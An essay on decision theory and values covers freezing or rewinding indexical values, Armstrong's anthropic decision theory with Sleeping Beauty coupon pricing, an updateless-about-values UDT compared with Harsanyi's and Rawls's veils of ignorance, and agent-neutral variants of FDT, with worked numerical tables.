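### Freezing values or rewinding them

An agent that finds its values unstable can either freeze them or rewind them to an earlier state. Suppose someone copied Alice yesterday, and she has since learned that she is copy 1. Tonight someone will copy her again. By her present values, she gains if tonight's copies care about each other, so she has a reason to freeze her values before the copies diverge. But she gains nothing by starting to care about yesterday's copy 2. Freezing her values would not make her care about copy 2, but rewinding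 them to the day before yesterday would.

Dai expects that an artificial agent will freeze its values if it judges its decision theory by its own present standards. A human might instead decide that the change in her values was a mistake and undo it. He points out that if she began by caring about everyone, and returned to the values she held before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. He doesn't say whether she should freeze her values or undo the change. In a later discussion, one participant thought that people should resolve to keep caring about future copies, but saw no particular reason to undo earlier changes. The participant added that ordinary moral arguments and arguments from decision theory could still lead copies to treat each other well.

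Freezing therefore removes very little selfishness. Alice ends up caring about all her future copies, and Bob about all of his. Alice would still choose 1 unit of pleasure for a copy of herself over 1,000 for a copy of Bob. Their values are stable and no longer contain the word "me", but they still conflict. The agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and the one that wants as few as possible never had indexical values, so this argument gives neither a reason to change.

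In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists indexical values as an unsolved problem. UDT's utility function assigns numbers to histories of the world, which don't mark any one person as "me". The theory avoids the instability by assuming that agents don't have indexical values, but humans seem to have them.

### What a selfish agent should pay

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that selfishness is hard even to define once there are copies. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one agent, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. If it lands tails, the machine creates both in separate, identical rooms. The two differ only in their names. The machine offers each agent it creates a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Whatever one decides, the other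 would decide too.

An agent who buys the coupon at price x loses x after heads and gains 1 − x after tails. The coupon's value depends on whose gains she counts.

| What the agent cares about | Expected value of buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| The total for both agents | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2 | 67p |
| The average for the agents who exist | 1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x | 50p |
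| Only Beauty, who may not exist after heads | 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4 | 67p |
| Beauty after tails, and whoever exists after heads | 1/4 × (−x) + 1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x | 50p |

The last two rows both describe selfish agents. In one, Beauty identifies with a particular body, and in the other with anyone psychologically identical to her, as long as there is only one such person. These agents agree about the coin and about how to decide, but they pay different prices. Armstrong concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents who can change their definition of it will have a reason to do so.

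The calculations assume that if both agents exist, either both buy or neither does. Armstrong calls such a restriction a linking. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Two identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which confirms the belief. If they believe they will choose differently, they will still reason identically and make the same choice, so that belief is false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. It then maximises expected utility, using the ordinary probabilities for the coin.

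Armstrong describes the theory as a version of UDT for cases where agents are uncertain who or where they are. He notes that it also needs an agreed way for non-identical agents to divide their gains. Like UDT, the theory takes an agent's preferences as given and works out a price from them. Dai asks where the preferences in such cases are supposed to come from.

### Whether the later self has to obey

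Even the limited result about copies depends on how much authority an earlier self has over a later one. DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that an agent should do what is best from its perspective when it acts, unless its earlier self has actually bound it. If the two selves together do worse than they could have, their separate decisions caused the loss, and neither fully controlled the other. On this view, the copy that takes 1 unit for itself makes no mistake.

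The usual reply, as given in *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, is to ask why anyone would build agents that update if those agents will want to stop updating as soon as possible. *Coherent care* replies instead that an agent is essentially a set of related decisions with a continuing purpose. Someone who judges each decision separately overlooks this.

DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, so the egoist would still rewrite herself before the copying. But his objection matters more for the stronger proposal that an agent should ignore its values even if no earlier self had the chance to bind it.

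### Uncertainty about which agent one is

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argued that agents following functional decision theory (FDT) cooperate only when they gain by it. One commenter's remaining hope was that, under a complete version of updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should return to a state in which it didn't know which agent it was. The commenter hadn't thought about the idea much and said it might be crazy.

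Paul Christiano asks how far back an agent should go in choosing the state of knowledge from which to judge its decisions. He has no doubts about using roughly what he knew in 2012. He is less sure about using what he knew in 2011, when he was just starting to think about these arguments, or an idealised version of his first coherent beliefs. He could go back further, to a state in which he is mostly ignorant of his own values, or even to one in which he doesn't know basic arithmetic.

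Standard UDT doesn't go back this far, since the agent's utility function U stays the same whatever the agent observes. To make an agent updateless about its values, we have to treat U as something it learns. If it gives probability p1 to having the utility function U1, p2 to having U2, and so on, then a policy f is worth

p1 × E[U1 | f] + p2 × E[U2 | f] + …

Moral philosophers know a similar idea as the veil of ignorance. In the 1950s, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies with an equal chance of being any of their members, and argued that she would pick the one with the highest average utility. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their talents, their social position or what they consider a good life. He thought they couldn't assign probabilities to these things and would choose rules that make the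 worst position as good as possible. Because Rawls's people don't know their goals, he has them seek goods useful for almost any goal, such as liberty and income.

Harsanyi and Rawls used the veil to work out what is fair or just. Neither claimed that a person who knows her position and ignores the result is mistaken about how to get what she wants. The proposal about UDT is more ambitious, because the agent would carry out the policy even after learning who it is, just as it pays the stranger after seeing the coin land heads.

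### One hundred units and a coin

Suppose a fair coin gives 100 units of material to one of two agents, one of which values only gardens and the other only libraries. Each agent's utility is the square root of the number of units that go to its cause, so the first few units matter most. The table gives expected utilities before the toss. The last column shows the value of each arrangement to someone who thinks she is equally likely to be either agent.

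| | Garden agent | Library agent | Behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would keep everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both would share equally | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Only the garden agent would share | 3.54 | 8.54 | 6.04 |

If both agents keep what they get, each has an even chance of √100 or nothing, which averages 5. If both share, each is certain of √50, or about 7.07, so someone behind the veil wants both to share. She would also rather have only the garden agent share than have neither share, even though the garden agent would then be worse off than if it had kept everything.

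The advantage of sharing depends on utility being the square root of the number of units. If utility instead equaled the number of units, each agent would expect 50 whether both kept everything or both shared. Harsanyi's chooser would then be indifferent, but Rawls's people would still prefer sharing because it leaves the worse-off agent with 50 units instead of none.

Agents with linear utility can still gain from cooperating if their goals are easier to achieve in different circumstances. A participant in another discussion imagined one world where lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and a second where the reverse holds. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a lollipop maximiser each have 100 units of material, and each unit makes one easy object or a tenth of a hard one. If they think both worlds equally likely and work separately, each expects 55 of its own objects. If both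 always make whatever is easy, each has an even chance of getting 200 of its own objects or none, for an expected 100. The participant thought that a paperclip maximiser following UDT would therefore hand over its material in the first world, provided the lollipop maximiser would have done the same in the second.

### An agent that already knows what it wants

Now suppose the garden agent knows its values and has just received the 100 units. Keeping them gives it a utility of 10, and sharing gives it 7.07. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post objected that such an agent therefore has no incentive to become updateless about its values. The egoist had a reason to rewrite herself because her values at the time favoured the change, but the garden agent's values give it no reason to disregard what it knows about them.

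The garden agent may still share if it is updateless about the coin. Before the toss, it expects 7.07 if both agents share and 5 if neither does, so it gains by sharing if its choice is closely enough linked to the other agent's. But this is ordinary acausal trade, and the agent can take part while knowing exactly what it values. If the choices aren't linked, sharing lowers its expected utility from 5 to 3.54, so it would share only if it also ignored its values.

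The objector made a similar point about agents that become updateless about their values because they expect others to do the same. If their decisions are already correlated enough for that to work, they can cooperate directly. Direct cooperation needs a much less extreme decision theory, and any theory under which an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself might be enough. The proposer agreed that the proposed scenario wasn't likely, and said only that it was the most plausible way for UDT itself to lead to good results for humanity.

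An agent has an incentive to change its future values if it doesn't yet know what they will be. Suppose a woman has 100 units to spend tomorrow, and today she values the square root of the units spent on gardens plus the square root of those spent on libraries. Overnight, she will come to care about only one of the two, each equally likely. If she does nothing, she will spend everything on one cause, which is worth 10 by her present values. If she can arrange to wake up caring about both equally, she will spend 50 on each, which is worth 14.14. Her reason for the change comes from her present values, so someone who cared only about gardens today would arrange to keep caring only about gardens.

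### Who one might have been

Someone behind the veil also needs probabilities for which agent she is. With a probability p of being the garden agent, she wants whoever receives the material to divide it so that

gardens' share / libraries' share = (p / (1 − p))².

At p = 1/2 this is an even split, but at p = 3/4 gardens get 90 units and libraries 10. At p = 99%, libraries get about a hundredth of a unit. Depending on the prior, the same veil can therefore lead to a compromise or to something close to the garden agent's original goal.

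She also has to compare the two utility functions, and expected utility theory doesn't determine a common scale for different agents. Multiplying the library agent's utilities by 3 doesn't change that agent's choices. But it changes her choice behind the veil. She would now give 90 units to libraries, even if she thinks she is equally likely to be either agent.

The theory also does not determine which agents belong on the list. The participant who defended the bargain over lollipops also discussed an agent who wants as much pain as possible. If pain were easier to produce than pleasure, this agent could ask everyone else for their resources on the same grounds. The participant said agreeing would be nuts. That seems right, but excluding this agent, or giving it a tiny probability, requires a judgement about values. Armstrong raises a related doubt about people who might never have existed,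 since it is unclear whether the veil can cover ignorance of one's own existence.

Standard UDT already needs someone to supply a prior, which *Coherent care* calls "a real cost" of the theory. An agent that is updateless about its values also needs a prior over those values. One objector noted that the values an agent behind the veil expects to have may differ from those of agents elsewhere, which would limit what it could gain from those agents.

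One might try to avoid these choices by removing every preference. In another discussion, someone suggested that the less informed agent could choose both a policy and a method for learning values, without starting from a utility function. They then withdrew the idea because that agent couldn't judge whether one combination of policy and method was better than another. The revised proposal was to go back to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how one's values should change. This would bring UDT closer to an ethical theory, but different agents would go back to different preferences.

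The veil would produce universal values only if all agents had the same prior over values and the same scale for comparing them. Otherwise they could all follow the procedure and still disagree. An agent with p = 3/4 would divide the material 90 to 10, while an agent with p = 1/2 would divide it equally.

### The ego in the utility function

Another commenter on Soares's post argued for impartial values without requiring the agent to forget anything. In FDT, it doesn't matter whose body carries out a decision, but the agent still evaluates the results by its own utility function. The commenter wrote that FDT removes the "Cartesian specialness of the ego" from decisions but keeps it for utility. An agent-neutral version would remove it from both and count everyone's utility. The commenter had spent about ten hours on the idea and thought it might be crazy.

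The two changes are independent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, an agent-neutral player adds their own payoff to a stranger's, even though the stranger's reasoning has no connection with theirs.

| | Against a copy | Against a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, own payoff only | defect | defect |
| CDT, sum of payoffs | cooperate | cooperate |
| FDT, own payoff only | cooperate | defect |
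| FDT, sum of payoffs | cooperate | cooperate |

Adopting FDT changes how a selfish agent treats its copy, but not how it treats a stranger. The agent would treat a stranger differently if it counted the stranger's payoff as well as its own, which a CDT agent can also do.

FDT makes the first change because an agent and its exact copy can't choose differently. Ignoring other people's utility involves no such impossibility. An agent can predict exactly how much pain an act will cause a stranger and still give that pain no weight.

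The commenter thought the idea fitted well with *Compassionate Moral Realism*, a book by the philosopher Colin Marshall. Marshall argues that compassion is a way of perceiving other creatures' pains, pleasures and desires as they really are. Someone without compassion may know every fact about another person's pain and still be out of touch with it. If he is right, the agent that predicts a stranger's pain and ignores it does lack something, a kind of perception, but his argument for valuing it doesn't rely on FDT. Another participant was very sceptical of the book.

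Even the commenter saw no reason to think that an agent would need compassion to become powerful. A single dominant agent might follow ordinary FDT indefinitely without wanting to change. Anyone who wanted an artificial agent to be compassionate would therefore have to develop the agent-neutral theory and build it in from the start. A third participant thought that many people already learn something close to this theory, though probably from experience rather than by nature.
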